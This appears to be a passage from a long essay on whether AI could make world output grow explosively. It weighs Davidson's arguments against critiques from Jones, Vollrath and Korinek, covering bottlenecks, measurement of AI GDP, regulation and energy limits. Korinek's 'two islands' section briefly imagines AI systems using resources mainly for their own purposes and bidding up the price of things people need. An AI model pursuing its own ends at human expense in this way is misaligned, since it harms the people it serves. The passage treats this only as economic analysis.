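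Some historical evidence supports his reply. Jones and Tonetti estimate that since 1950, machines in American business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at their tasks. They also estimate that if machines had improved just as fast but firms had automated no more tasks after 1950, at least 87% of the rise in total factor productivity (the part of output growth that more capital and labour can't explain) would have disappeared. So fast progress at a fixed set of tasks achieves little, as Benjamin Jones argued, but economies have avoided that problem by automating more tasks.

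The 87% is uncertain because Jones and Tonetti relied on an AI research tool to judge which tasks firms had automated in each decade, a step they call heroic. If automation was half as fast as the tool estimated, the machines' lead falls from 3.6 points a year to at least 0.1. They also call the paper preliminary.

Jones and Tonetti show that if a firm switches from a worker to a machine as soon as their costs are equal, the switch itself adds nothing to output. The gain comes later, as the machine improves. But if an AI system were already far cheaper than a worker when it first became able to do a job, output would jump at once. The sudden gains in Davidson's example depend on AI being this cheap from the start.

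If some tasks can never be automated, the gains from automating the rest eventually stop. Jones and Tonetti suppose that 5% of tasks are like this, and suggest candidates such as running a kindergarten class or helping a dementia patient through a confused night. Perfecting the other 95% would raise output by a factor of 20^(σ/(1−σ)), which is 3.6 at their elasticity of 0.3 and 400 at Davidson's 2/3. After that, growth would depend on how fast people got better at the last 5%. Growth could still explode if machines became able to do those tasks too.

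Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which automation helps researchers find ideas, and new ideas lead to more automation. If automation continues much as it has in the past, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy becomes like the computer industry, incomes become infinite around 2060. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Chad Jones (2026) concludes from this kind of model that growth speeds up only once AI has automated the vast majority of what he calls weak links, the tasks that hold back the rest.

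Critics mostly dispute the pace of automation in these simulations. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reports that growth in Chad Jones's fastest scenario reaches 13% by 2040, and predicts at least 30% by then because AI will automate tasks sooner. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (March 2026) attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to how seriously each group takes weak links. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model in which growth can become infinite despite bottlenecks if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough.

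New goods might also ease these bottlenecks. Vollrath wrote that if AI invented an entirely new kind of product, people would spend money on it, and growth could stay high for at least a while. Korinek told Understanding AI that much of the growth from very advanced AI would come from new goods and better quality rather than larger quantities. But he also expected anything only people can provide, such as human connection, to become relatively more expensive. A new good is therefore also subject to the Baumol effect. Once AI can make it cheaply, people spend a smaller share of their income on it, so AI would have to keep inventing new goods to sustain growth.

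Jones and Tonetti fix the number of tasks in their model, and inventors only find new ways to do them. They explain that adding a new task could lower output when every task is essential. That makes sense for a new step in a production process, which adds work, but not for a new product, which people can choose not to buy. Jones and Tonetti think a model with new products would give many of the same results, but they leave it to future research.

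### GATE and its single consumption good

The research organisation Epoch AI built the GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous) model, in which AI automation has much larger effects. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report that growth can exceed 20% a year once AI has automated only 30% of tasks, and 30% a year once it has automated 50–70%. They conclude that economists overrate Baumol effects.

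Tasks in GATE are complements too. The default value of ρ is −0.65, an elasticity of about 0.61, so bottlenecks are only slightly stronger than in Davidson's calculation. The formula for a one-time gain helps explain how growth can still be so fast. If AI perfects 30% of tasks and workers move to the rest, output rises by a factor of about 2.5 at this elasticity, or about 20% a year over five years. GATE is more complicated because it also tracks investment in computing, but this rough calculation shows that output can grow fast for a few years even if its ceiling is low.

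The speed of automation is also where GATE fits reality worst. In the default simulation, the world invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, and growth reaches 23% in 2027. Potlogea and Ho consider that growth figure extremely unlikely and can't fully explain why actual investment is so much lower. They also tried a version in which investors are uncertain about AI, developers capture only part of its benefits, and displaced workers can't change tasks. In this version, growth is 12% a year when AI has automated 40% of tasks and becomes explosive around full automation.

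None of these changes adds the bottleneck that Vollrath described. GATE has only one consumption good, which all tasks help to produce, so people in the model can't shift their spending from goods that AI improves quickly to goods that it barely improves. The Baumol effect therefore operates between tasks but not between goods.

How much it matters that GATE has only one good depends on how willing people are to replace one good with another. If goods replaced one another as easily as tasks do in GATE, splitting the single good into many would make no difference. If people are less willing to replace a live concert with a cheaper computer game than the default elasticity implies, slow-improving goods would hold growth back more than they do in GATE. In Potlogea and Ho's simulations, much stricter bottlenecks between tasks usually didn't prevent explosive growth, which makes the omission less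 serious. But those simulations also had very high investment and rapid automation.

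## Whether higher productivity becomes higher measured output

Vollrath and Korinek questioned whether higher productivity would become higher measured output, a problem that would remain even if AI overcame every bottleneck. Davidson defines explosive growth in terms of gross world product, but many of the growth models he relies on explain productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour, machines and land. At ordinary growth rates, economists can usually treat rising productivity as rising output. Vollrath thought this would fail if productivity grew by 30% a year, because people might choose to supply less labour and capital. Korinek thought GDP might leave out much of what an AI economy produces.

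### Working less as wages rise

People in rich countries work fewer hours a week and fewer weeks a year than their grandparents did. Vollrath thinks this is most likely because higher productivity lets them meet many of their needs with less effort. He imagines productivity growing by 30% a year, with only a third of that growth reaching wages. Real wages would still rise by 10% a year, doubling about every seven years. Someone who started work at 21 would earn almost four times as much by 35, even without a promotion. Vollrath sees no reason why that person couldn't then retire. Others might work 15 hours a week, or take every second year off to travel.

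The worker can save enough to retire at 35 by the standards of a 21-year-old, but not enough to keep up with everyone else. Suppose the worker keeps living on the starting wage and invests everything above it at a return of 10% a year. By 35, the savings are worth about 20 times the starting wage and bring in about twice the starting wage every year. People still at work then earn nearly four times the starting wage, and their pay doubles again in the next seven years.

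In Vollrath's extreme case, productivity rises by 30%, people cut labour and capital by 30%, and GWP doesn't grow. (A cut of 23% would be enough to keep GWP constant.) To hold output constant for long, people would have to halve their inputs every time productivity doubled. After ten years of 30% productivity growth, a 40-hour week would have shrunk to less than three hours, with capital cut in the same proportion.

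People have responded much less strongly than this in the past. Income per person in the richest countries kept rising steadily even as working hours fell. If each doubling of productivity led people to cut their inputs by a fifth, 30% productivity growth would still raise output by about 19% a year. More leisure could therefore keep growth below Davidson's threshold, but only a much stronger response would keep it near zero.

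Vollrath later applied the same reasoning to land, in a comment on *The Great Inflection*. In that 2023 debate, the research scientist Tamay Besiroglu and the economist Matt Clancy disagreed about how likely it was that AI able to do most or all human tasks would make growth at least ten times as fast as in the past century, for at least a decade. Besiroglu put the probability at 65% and Clancy at 10–20%. Vollrath imagined that AI made farming ten times as productive, perhaps with machines that recognise weeds and kill them with lasers. Farmers could then grow ten times as much food, or the same amount on a tenth of the land. He thought the second choice entirely reasonable, because the world already grows enough to feed everyone. That choice would be a great environmental success but would add nothing to agricultural output.

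The effect on total output depends on what happens to the inputs that farmers no longer need. Land that returns to forest adds nothing to GDP, but the workers and machines can make something else, as happened when American agriculture shrank. For the whole economy to stop growing, people would have to make Vollrath's choice in nearly every sector at once.

### Vollrath's probabilities

Davidson asked Vollrath how likely explosive growth would be if AI could replace people in all tasks. Vollrath put the chance at "like 0%" for GWP and about 20% for productivity. Davidson's own central estimate for GWP, given AI roughly this capable, is about 60%. Vollrath quoted the economist Alex Tabarrok as saying "The growth rate in heaven is zero". A post by Vollrath (2023) in *Economic Growth Blog* on whether AI will cause explosive growth is subtitled "You don't even need to read this. The answer is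 No."

His 20% for productivity is low partly because he thinks people overestimate how many things AI could improve. AI might invent a lighter material that makes planes cheaper, but he couldn't see how it would innovate on a massage, a restaurant meal or an exercise class. He also thinks people will sometimes not want an innovation. For example, he doesn't want dinner with his wife to be more efficient. He speculated that if AI sped up progress elsewhere, many people would turn to making things by hand and sell them specifically as inefficient.

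The estimate of about 0% for GWP is harder to defend, because the leisure argument depends on people doing the work. Davidson pointed out in their email exchange that if AI does most of the production as well as the research, people can work less without reducing the inputs to production. Vollrath at first took this to mean an economy that needed hardly any inputs, which he thought implausible for the next 50 to 100 years because capital would not disappear nearly as fast as labour. Davidson explained that he meant robots replacing workers, so that

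Y = A × K

Output then depends only on technology and machines, so more leisure no longer lowers it.

Vollrath agreed that this is probably right eventually. But he thought people might still choose to have fewer machines, and he asked how many robot servants one family could use. He accepted Davidson's summary that people might prefer less capital and slower growth even if the economy could grow by 30% a year without anyone working. Vollrath gave the 0% on the assumption that AI could do every task, so his argument about working hours doesn't support it, and only his argument that people would stop wanting more remains.

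### Catching up with rich countries

Most people are a long way from having everything they want. Davidson pointed out that average world income is about a sixth of the American average, so if AI helped everyone catch up, gross world product would rise sixfold. At 30% growth a year, that would take about seven years.

Vollrath called this a good counterargument. Billions of people still lack the durable goods that are normal in rich countries, so limits on demand might have little effect for a while. He said 30% growth would soon make everyone rich enough for those limits to matter, but conceded that this might still be 100 years away. This is a large concession, because seven years of 30% growth would be explosive by Davidson's definition.

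Jones doubted that AI would cause the catch-up at all. Davidson had given him a more ambitious version of the argument. Average output per person is about $10,000 a year, and some people consume more than $1 million a year. If AI gave everyone that much, GWP per person would rise 100-fold, which would take about 18 years at 30% annual growth. Davidson thought this would not require much new physical infrastructure.

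Jones replied that this was a different subject from growth at the technological frontier, which is what models of AI and growth describe. Most countries don't make full use of existing technology. Average income in the United States is around 100 times that of the poorest countries, and economists typically explain such gaps by weak property rights and contracts, corruption, political instability and civil conflict. Jones had seen no argument that AI would solve these problems. He added that incomes within rich countries also stay unequal for a long time, for reasons that theories of average growth don't address. He granted that faster growth would be more achievable if AI did overcome these obstacles.

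Davidson answered that poor countries also lack skilled workers, a shortage that AI could relieve directly. He believed that cognitive test scores explain a lot of the variation in income between countries. He also noted that highly skilled people who move to poor countries typically earn salaries not far below what they would earn in a rich country. He took this to mean that poor countries would be much richer if they had enough skilled labour.

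The salaries are weaker evidence than he suggests. Skilled people can earn a lot in a poor country partly because there are few of them, and this premium would shrink if AI made expertise plentiful. AI could improve medical advice or engineering in a country with weak courts, but firms might still hesitate to build factories they could lose.

History gives some support to both sides. Clancy and Besiroglu discussed East Asian economies, including China, South Korea, Hong Kong and Singapore, which at times grew by more than 10% a year while they caught up with richer countries. Besiroglu cited them as precedents for very fast growth. Clancy replied that economists don't usually attribute those episodes to a sudden influx of intelligence. The episodes show that catch-up growth can be several times faster than normal growth. But many other countries had access to the same foreign technology and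 didn't grow nearly as fast, which fits Jones's emphasis on governance.

### What billionaires buy

Davidson also took the argument further with Vollrath. He said that some people have incomes 10 to 1,000 times the American average, so if everyone caught up with them, GWP would rise 60-fold to 6,000-fold.

Vollrath thought this comparison supported his own side. He estimated that Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, is roughly 60,000 times as wealthy as himself, but he was sure that Bezos doesn't own 60,000 times as many refrigerators. Bezos puts most of his income into investments that make him richer. Vollrath guessed that he spends the rest largely on things that take a lot of work by design, like a suit made from yarn that Peruvian villagers spun by hand. If everyone turned to such goods as they became richer, productivity growth would slow.

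Davidson was still confused. If everyone bought what Bezos buys, and prices stayed the same, surely average consumption would rise to Bezos's level. Vollrath answered with an imaginary economy of 99 ordinary people and one Bezos. Each ordinary person consumes one unit of goods, which takes one unit of inputs to make. Bezos consumes 10,000 units, and each takes two units of inputs. Vollrath then compared this economy with one in which everybody consumes as Bezos does:

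| | Output | Inputs | Output per unit of input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only Bezos consumes like Bezos | 10,099 | 20,099 | 0.502 |
| Everyone consumes like Bezos | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 0.500 |

Productivity falls slightly, as Vollrath wanted to show, but output rises 99-fold because the economy uses about 100 times as many inputs. This is the reverse of his opening argument, that productivity could soar without much increase in output. Vollrath doubted that anyone would want to use so many resources to give everyone a llama-hair suit. But Davidson thought robots and AI systems would make it possible to multiply inputs on that scale.

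Robots couldn't supply everything in the basket, though. Vollrath noted that nobody can mass-produce a bespoke suit, because people value the inefficient way it is made. If people value something because another person spent hours on it, the average person can never buy more of those hours than the average person works. This firmly limits consumption of hand-spun yarn and personal attention, but not of large houses or private planes, which robots could build.

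Vollrath was confident that productivity would level off, but didn't know whether it would do so at 2, 10, 100 or 1,000 times today's level. He was open to the last two figures and thought productivity could take decades or centuries to reach them. If it grew by 30% a year, it would reach 100 times today's level in less than 18 years. A ceiling that high leaves plenty of room for explosive growth, so it is hard to reconcile with a near-zero probability of such growth.

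### Weapons, health and self-replicating robots

Demand for some things may have no natural limit. Vollrath accepted that governments competing for influence might keep buying weapons as AI made them cheaper. GDP includes government spending on weapons, so an arms race could produce very fast measured growth without making anyone's life better.

Other contests would barely show up in GDP. Clancy expected rival advertisers, and companies fighting over patents, to use AI against one another. Advertising is a cost of selling something else, and GDP counts only the thing sold. If two soft-drink companies each ran a million AI-written campaigns and sold the same number of drinks as before, the AI's work would add nothing to GDP.

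Davidson then asked Vollrath about robots that could mine raw materials and build factories to make more robots, all without human help. Their number could grow exponentially until resources ran out. To allow for Vollrath's argument about demand, Davidson assumed that these robots couldn't directly provide haircuts, massages or the services of a priest, and that extra robot butlers would get in the way. People might then build only enough robots for their immediate needs, or they might build huge numbers for health research or military advantage. Davidson asked whether limited demand would prevent the second outcome.

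Vollrath thought health might differ from refrigerators and cars because people will probably always want more of it, even if the improvements are tiny. "I always want more health," he wrote, "but I won't always want more butlers." Demand for health might even grow faster as life gets better, since a longer life is worth more to someone who enjoys it. He could therefore imagine people continuing to produce robots for medical research, or letting the robots reproduce indefinitely.

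His most important concession is that a single purpose with unlimited demand can justify building more and more robots, even if people have enough of everything else. GDP would include the robots because it counts new machines as investment, but it would be a poor guide to the results of their research. It includes what people spend on treatment but not the extra years of life, so a cheap cure for a common cancer could add very little to GDP.

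### Two trading islands

Korinek's first reaction to Davidson's draft was to ask "growth in what?" Economists designed GDP to measure production for people. It counts final goods, meaning what people consume and the long-lasting equipment firms invest in. It doesn't separately count intermediate goods, which producers use up to make something else. If a baker turns $1 of flour into a $3 loaf, GDP rises by $3 rather than $4, because the price of the loaf already includes the flour.

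Korinek notes that GDP counts the building of an AI system's server farm as investment. But most of what the system uses from day to day, such as electricity and maintenance, counts as an intermediate good. If AI systems use more and more of these inputs, mainly for their own purposes, their economy can expand while the output of final goods for people hardly changes.

He illustrates this with two islands that trade with each other. Humans live on one, where technology is fairly stagnant, and sell simple goods like oil. AI systems live on the other, where technology doubles every year, and sell amazing services. The humans are delighted with these services but spend only a small part of their income on them, and they pay more for energy every year because the AIs demand so much of it. Human GDP therefore rises only modestly. If the AIs compiled their own GDP, it would almost double every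 year. Korinek writes that this could go on indefinitely.

He considers something like an AI takeoff with relatively stagnant human GDP to be one of the central scenarios. Human GDP could even fall if AI systems bid up the price of scarce resources that people need.

In the example, the humans on the island own the oil, so a higher price raises their income as well as their energy bills. People who own no oil could become poorer, but the humans as a group should gain from the trade. The whole group would lose only if the AI systems owned the resources or obtained them for less than their full value.

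Korinek's stagnation scenario also depends on how the AI economy expands. If it built more and more server farms, robots and power stations, investment would soar, raising GDP. Stagnation is more likely if AI systems mostly improve what they do with existing equipment, or if statisticians stop counting machines that don't serve people.

Davidson adopted the distinction in his exchange with Jones, saying he wanted to separate the growth of human GDP from that of AI GDP, which can include what AI systems and robots consume. He thought AI GDP could plausibly grow by 30% a year for longer. That partly answers the objection that people will run out of things to want, because the AI systems' own demand might continue. But it also changes the forecast, since human consumption could stagnate while AI GDP grew explosively.

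### Measuring the AI island

Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, build a rough set of accounts for the United States by imagining all the country's AI data centres and research laboratories on one island, which imports electricity and human labour. AI GDP is the value of what the island produces minus the value of these imports. They treat training a new model as investment, much as national accounts treat other research.

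To estimate production, they start from the electricity that data centres use. From this they work out how many hours the AI chips ran, and they value those hours at rental prices. They assume that companies split their computing about equally between developing models and running them for users. For 2025 their accounts look like this:

| Component | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Computing for training and research | 109.6 |
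| Revenue from AI services | 164.4 |
| Electricity | −11.9 |
| Labour for AI services | −11.0 |
| Data-centre labour | −0.4 |
| AI GDP | 250.7 |

The total is close to the revenue of American passenger airlines, and less than 1% of American GDP. In current dollars, it grew about 145% a year in 2024 and 2025. After adjusting for quality, Korinek and McKelvey find that it grew about 2,600% a year.

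Falling prices account for most of the difference. The price of a given amount of text from a model of a given ability fell by about 97% a year. But models' answers became about 2.2 times as long each year, so the effective price fell by 94%, and a dollar bought about 16 times as much as the year before. Spending on running models rose about 2.4-fold a year, so by this measure their output rose about 39-fold a year. Output from training grew more slowly, nearly ninefold a year.

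An economy can therefore contain a sector that grows far faster than 30% a year while total GDP grows at an ordinary pace. But the 2,600% figure depends heavily on the quality adjustment, which relies on standard tests of AI ability. Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge that the connection between test scores and economic value is uncertain. People may use a powerful model for a simple or unimportant task. By Vollrath's reasoning about demand, 16 answers for the price of one are rarely worth 16 times as much to the reader as a single answer.

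Korinek and McKelvey calculate that if all the quality gains in AI had passed directly into final goods, American growth would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025. They present this as an upper bound and don't claim that mismeasurement already changes the headline figures much. Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026) adds that GDP already includes spending on AI because AI is bought and sold on the market. This is consistent with most AI output being intermediate, since GDP counts that output once, in the price of the final product. The official figures may still miss improvements in what each dollar buys.

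Korinek and McKelvey compare AI with semiconductors, whose quality also rose enormously as their prices collapsed. Economists have looked for unmeasured growth from computers and the internet and found too little to explain the productivity slowdown of the past two decades. Korinek and McKelvey think AI could be different because earlier technologies needed people to work alongside them. Once AI can do a person's job, customers will compare its price with that person's wages instead of with the price of last year's AI. The price might then fall more slowly or even rise, and growth in AI capacity could translate much more directly into GDP.

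This makes Korinek's scenario of stagnant human GDP less clear-cut than it was in his review. The two economies could diverge indefinitely in the islands example, but in the 2026 paper they might also converge, and measured growth might then speed up abruptly. The paper's AI systems are also much closer to ordinary machines, since they have no well-being of their own and the island exports most of its services to people. So the figures show how strongly measured growth depends on the treatment of quality, but they are not evidence that an economy of AI systems producing for themselves has begun to form.

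### Rapid change without rapid GWP growth

Korinek thinks an AI takeoff could happen but doubts that it would show up in human GDP, so his objection is only about measurement. Jones's point about governance is about actual economic change, because people in a country that can't make use of new technology stay poor however output is measured.

Vollrath doubts both that AI would bring rapid change and that such change would make measured output grow explosively. Given AI that can do everything people do, he thinks it 80% likely that even productivity won't grow explosively. The remaining 20% covers futures in which technology improves extraordinarily fast but people use the gains to work less, save resources or buy handmade goods. He would welcome such a future but wouldn't call it explosive growth. Davidson's replies are strongest against the second doubt, since Vollrath conceded that people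 in poor countries want far more than they have and that demand for health may never run out.

The objections also affect what economic forecasts can show about AI. Davidson looked to such forecasts for a reason to reject transformative AI, which he defines by GWP growth. But if Korinek is right, AI could transform the world in other ways while GWP grows at 3%, so even a very reliable GWP forecast couldn't rule that out. Korinek's reasoning also makes 30% GWP growth less likely, because AI could become as capable as Davidson expects without producing it. Davidson's 2023 report avoids this problem by defining takeoff by the share of cognitive work that AI can do, which doesn't depend on what people buy or what GDP includes.

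## How fast and for how long

Davidson and his reviewers largely agreed that growth of 30% a year is more plausible for a decade than for a century, even when they disagreed about whether such growth could begin at all. Jones wrote that reaching 30% "strikes me as very unlikely", but he gave no probability and allowed that he might be wrong. Davidson considers Jones's review more positive overall than a critic on an online forum had implied.

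Jones doubted that growth would reach 30%, partly because of bottlenecks. He also thought that 30% was extreme in itself, and that the cost of replacing equipment and resistance from those who stood to lose would slow growth long before it reached that rate.

### What 30% growth adds up to

Jones wrote that with 30% annual growth, income per person doubles every 2.5 years and rises 1,000-fold in 25 years. The doubling time is closer to 2.6 years, so income rises about 700-fold in 25 years. His figure of a 250-billion-fold rise over a century is correct.

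| Years of 30% growth | Income multiple | Years to reach the same multiple at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.7 | 66 |
| 10 | 14 | 132 |
| 25 | 706 | 331 |
| 50 | about 500,000 | 662 |
| 100 | about 250 billion | 1,325 |

He compared this with all past progress. Average income in the United States is about 100 times what a person needs to survive, so he reasoned that a 1,000-fold rise would repeat the gains of all human history ten times over in 25 years. The "ten" comes from dividing 1,000 by 100, which exaggerates the difference. Income has doubled 6.6 times over human history and would double 9.5 times in 25 years of 30% growth. The comparison is still startling, because income would rise another 100-fold in less than 18 years.

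Davidson replied that income per person leaves out much of what early technology achieved. Between 10,000 BCE and 1500 CE, technology let far more people live on the same land without making them much richer. By Roodman's estimates, world output has risen about 46,000-fold since 10,000 BCE, or 15.5 doublings, and population growth accounts for nearly 11 of them. At 30% a year, output would take about 41 years to rise that much again.

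Davidson preferred to say that ten years of 30% growth would involve as much technological progress as the last 100 years, when growth was 3%. This is roughly right for total output, since 30% growth would take about 11 years to match a century of 3% growth. But part of that 3% came from population growth. Income per person in the richest countries has grown by about 2% a year, and 30% growth would match a century of that in seven and a half years.

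Jones called the point about population fair and said he might have overstated his comparison. He added that his choice of 25 years had been arbitrary, and that a great deal depends on how long the growth lasts. He thought a century of it would be practically the same as a mathematical singularity. Jones found such growth more plausible if Davidson meant a limited period, "like a decade". He didn't say that he now thought a decade of it was likely, and he didn't withdraw his verdict.

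Davidson agreed that 30% growth becomes less plausible the longer it is supposed to last. In the appendix on his probabilities, he counts growth as explosive if income per person rises by more than 30% a year for more than ten years, starting before 2100. Jones's most dramatic figures therefore describe a much longer run than Davidson was forecasting. But ten years of 30% growth would still make people about 14 times as rich, far more than the fourfold gain that Davidson expected from perfecting half of all tasks.

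### Replacing equipment and infrastructure

Jones doubted that an economy could double its productivity every two and a half years without brand-new equipment. The move from horses to airplanes took generations and left the world with many airports and few stables. A technology 1,000 times as productive as the airplane would presumably need an even larger change in a small fraction of the time, and would leave behind many useless planes, bankrupt businesses and unemployed workers.

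The growth equations give an idea of the scale. In an economy where machines do all the work, Davidson notes, growth can't stay above

s × Y/K − δ

where s and δ are again the rates of investment and wear, and Y/K is output per unit of capital. Suppose that buildings and equipment are worth three years of output and lose 5% of their value a year, a rough approximation for a rich country today. Investing a quarter of output then gives growth of 3.3%. Investing all of it, with nothing left to consume, gives 28%. So no amount of saving would be enough for lasting 30% growth unless capital became far more productive. If people still invested a quarter of output, each unit of capital would have to produce a little over four times as much as it does now.

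For a few years an economy can get around this limit by producing more with the buildings and machines it already has. Davidson's main answer to Jones was that AI could do this in services, because companies could run as many copies of an AI doctor or teacher as customers wanted. AI systems could also guide plumbers or factory workers in real time. Davidson inferred from the large pay differences between more and less skilled workers that such guidance would make the average worker much more productive.

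Rapid growth could plausibly begin this way. A fourfold rise in output from existing capital would raise output per unit of capital by about as much as the calculation above requires. But growth could continue at 30% only if new machines and AI systems kept earning that return despite the bottlenecks Davidson conceded. The pay differences are also weaker evidence than he suggests. A novice with perfect instructions still lacks a practised plumber's manual skill, and even doubling every worker's productivity would sustain 30% growth for less than three years.

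AI services also need their own infrastructure. A patient can consult an AI doctor on an ordinary phone, but someone has to build the data centre and supply it with electricity.

The 2021 report also gives precedents for fast growth. China's economy grew by an average of 9.5% a year between 1979 and 2018, so explosive growth would be only about three times as fast. People already run businesses that grow by 30% a year, and individuals adjust to their wealth rising at that rate and want more. Davidson adds that AI could work much faster than people.

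None of these examples closely resembles a whole world growing at 30% a year. China's economy grew about 34-fold in those 39 years while catching up with richer countries, and at 30% a year that growth would have taken under 14. A business growing at 30% a year can hire staff and buy equipment from an economy much larger than itself, but the world economy has to produce everything it uses to expand. The examples do suggest that people can cope with faster change than they usually experience.

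Bottlenecks may also matter for growth below 30%. Davidson thinks that if an unforeseen bottleneck prevents explosive growth, there is an 80% chance that growth will pass 5% before the bottleneck takes effect. He calls the figure somewhat arbitrary and bases it partly on China. He also recognises that the same bottleneck might already be slowing the richest countries.

### Resistance from owners, workers and governments

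Jones expected people to try to block technologies that would make their assets or skills worthless. His examples were companies that own airplanes and pilots who have spent years learning to fly them. Even at ordinary growth rates, governments already struggle with displaced workers and failing businesses, and he found it hard to imagine the politics of much faster change.

Jones thought that resistance to AI in service jobs would meaningfully slow growth. He wrote that doctors and lawyers would try to stop AI from displacing them, and that governments would be unlikely to dismiss nearly all of their own staff in the short run, since public employees often belong to powerful unions. Even without this resistance, he considered the Baumol effect enough to limit a surge.

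Davidson expected regulation to stop AI from directly replacing professionals in many places, but he thought AI could do most of the work while a qualified person gave it legal approval. Jones saw a dilemma in this, because if the law still requires a doctor for part of the work, that part becomes the bottleneck.

How much the bottleneck matters depends on how long approval takes. If approving the AI's work takes a doctor a tenth of the time the whole job used to take, each doctor can handle ten times as much work. Patients would benefit greatly, but better AI could not raise that number further unless checking also became quicker. Even if every profession made the same tenfold gain, the increase would fall short of the 14-fold rise that a decade of 30% growth requires.

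Davidson conceded that political resistance could delay explosive growth significantly, but he didn't think it would prevent it permanently. If AI produces growth that keeps accelerating on its own, a 20-year delay moves explosive growth back by 20 years. But if AI produces one large gain, slow adoption spreads the gain out enough to prevent explosive growth. A fourfold rise in output means growth of about 32% a year over five years, 7% over 20 years and 3.5% over 40.

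Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) describes the second possibility. It lists organisational and political change among the factors that can hold back everything else, and predicts that large changes from AI will take a few decades rather than a year or two. Jones and Tonetti calculated a gain of less than a fifth for all remote computer work, which would add less than one percentage point a year to growth if spread over 20 years.

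*Explosive growth from AI automation* lists the intensity of regulation and physical bottlenecks in production among its key unanswered questions.

### One permissive region

Davidson thinks resistance would fail because it would have to succeed everywhere. If a single region let AI and robots automate its economy, its output would grow explosively. Other regions would probably copy it, and if they didn't, its economy would eventually make up most of gross world product.

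The second route takes longer than it sounds. Suppose that the permissive region grows by 30% a year while everyone else continues at 3%:

| Region's share of world output at the start | Years until its share is half | Growth of its economy by then | Years until its share is 90% | Growth of its economy by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | 177-fold | 29 | about 2,100-fold |
| 5% | 13 | 28-fold | 22 | about 330-fold |
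| 25% | 5 | 3.4-fold | 14 | 41-fold |

World growth would still be only about 27% when the region's share reached 90%, so the region would have to grow faster than 30% for the world to cross Davidson's threshold.

A small country would therefore need decades of explosive growth before it could make world growth explosive. Jones and Davidson both find such a long run less plausible than a short one. The country would also need enormous amounts of energy and raw materials, which its neighbours might refuse to sell. A region with a quarter of world output, roughly the share of the United States, could make world growth explosive much sooner. But a country of that size has many airlines, doctors and public employees, so it is more likely to face the resistance that Jones described.

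Copying is the more promising route. Other governments might decide that they can't risk falling behind a rival that doubles its economy every three years, especially if it spends some of the new wealth on weapons. Davidson's argument is strongest if one large economy goes first and competition pushes the others to follow. But he can't assume that they would follow, because many countries have failed to copy richer ones even when they had good reasons to.

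### Energy and other physical limits

Korinek suggested that the report more explicitly discuss the physical limits to growth, such as the energy supply of AI systems. Companies can copy software in moments but need years to build power stations.

Energy use also gives a rough idea of how long 30% growth could last on Earth. People use about 20 trillion watts, and about 170,000 trillion watts of sunlight reach the planet. If energy use rose in step with output, it would equal all of that sunlight after about 35 years. Making everything ten times as energy-efficient would add less than nine years. At 2% growth, the same limit is about 450 years away. These figures don't rule out a decade of explosive growth, but a century of it on Earth is very hard to imagine unless output comes to need almost no energy.

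Davidson uses biology to show that growth faster than 30% a year is possible in nature. Bacteria can double in number every ten minutes in ideal conditions, and some plankton double every day. Such growth is brief, though. If a single bacterium's descendants kept doubling every ten minutes, they would outweigh the Earth within a day, but they run out of food long before that.

Physical limits also matter for growth models in which output becomes infinite. Robert Solow joked about the difference between a quantity that eventually passes every bound and one that will "exceed any stated bound before Christmas". Like Roodman, Davidson replies that a model can be accurate within limits and fail outside them, as Newton's mechanics fails for objects moving close to the speed of light. He expects the feedback between output and technology to weaken once people use the available resources about as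 well as possible. The existence of such limits is only weak evidence that the economy has already reached them.

A limit in one essential activity could arrive much sooner. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Chad Jones considered an economy in which each task has its own productivity. If productivity in even one essential task reaches a maximum, that eventually limits productivity in the whole economy. Travel may be such a task. In his review, Jones wondered whether the airplane's successor might be an underground railway that crosses the United States in one minute. A train covering 4,000 kilometres in that time, accelerating for half the journey and braking for the rest, would subject its passengers to about 450 times the force of gravity. If that force were limited to normal gravity, the trip would take at least 21 minutes.

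Davidson accepts that productivity must have a ceiling but gives two reasons why growth could still be very fast. First, if machines do all the work, an economy at the ceiling can keep growing by building more machines. Second, the ceiling may be far away. He finds it significant that, among the economy's huge number of tasks, no essential one has yet permanently stopped productivity growth. People may be good at improving such tasks or finding substitutes for them, as when a video call replaces a flight.

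The second reason supports a forecast of a few decades better than the first. Building more machines requires more energy and materials, so it runs into the limits that Korinek raised. The historical record is more encouraging, but it comes from a period when productivity grew by at most a few percent a year. At 30% a year, the economy would reach any remaining limits more than ten times sooner.

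### How long until people have everything they want

The unsigned reviewer who had spent seven hours on the report approached the question by asking how much one person could consume. The reviewer took $4 billion a year as a rough upper limit, because Bill Gates's net worth rose by about that much between 2017 and 2018. Average world output per person was $23,038 in 2017, and if it grew 30% a year, it would take 46 years to reach $4 billion.

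A larger population would hardly change how long the rise takes. If world population doubled to 15 billion, an estimate of how many people the Earth can support, it would take less than 50 years. With 100 billion people, it would take 56 years. The reviewer estimated that the same rise would take 600 to 800 years at 2% growth.

A rise in net worth is a poor measure of consumption, because most of it is wealth that the owner never spends. The limit could easily be much lower than $4 billion. But compounding makes the exact figure less important than it seems:

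| Highest possible consumption per person | Years at 30% growth | Years at 2% growth |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million a year | 14 | 190 |
| $100 million a year | 32 | 423 |
| $4 billion a year | 46 | 609 |
| $100 billion a year | 58 | 772 |

Growth of 30% would reach any limit in this range within about six decades. The reviewer asked what the point of further AI research would be after that. The reviewer doubted that explosive growth could last much longer than a few decades, because people have limited lifespans and limited space, so even an infinite supply of goods would be of limited use to them.

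Davidson liked the idea of using Gates's consumption as a benchmark. He replied that research could keep improving technology and so raise consumption further without using more resources. He thought this might allow 30% growth to last longer than the calculation suggests. The reviewer agreed that growth might continue for many reasons.

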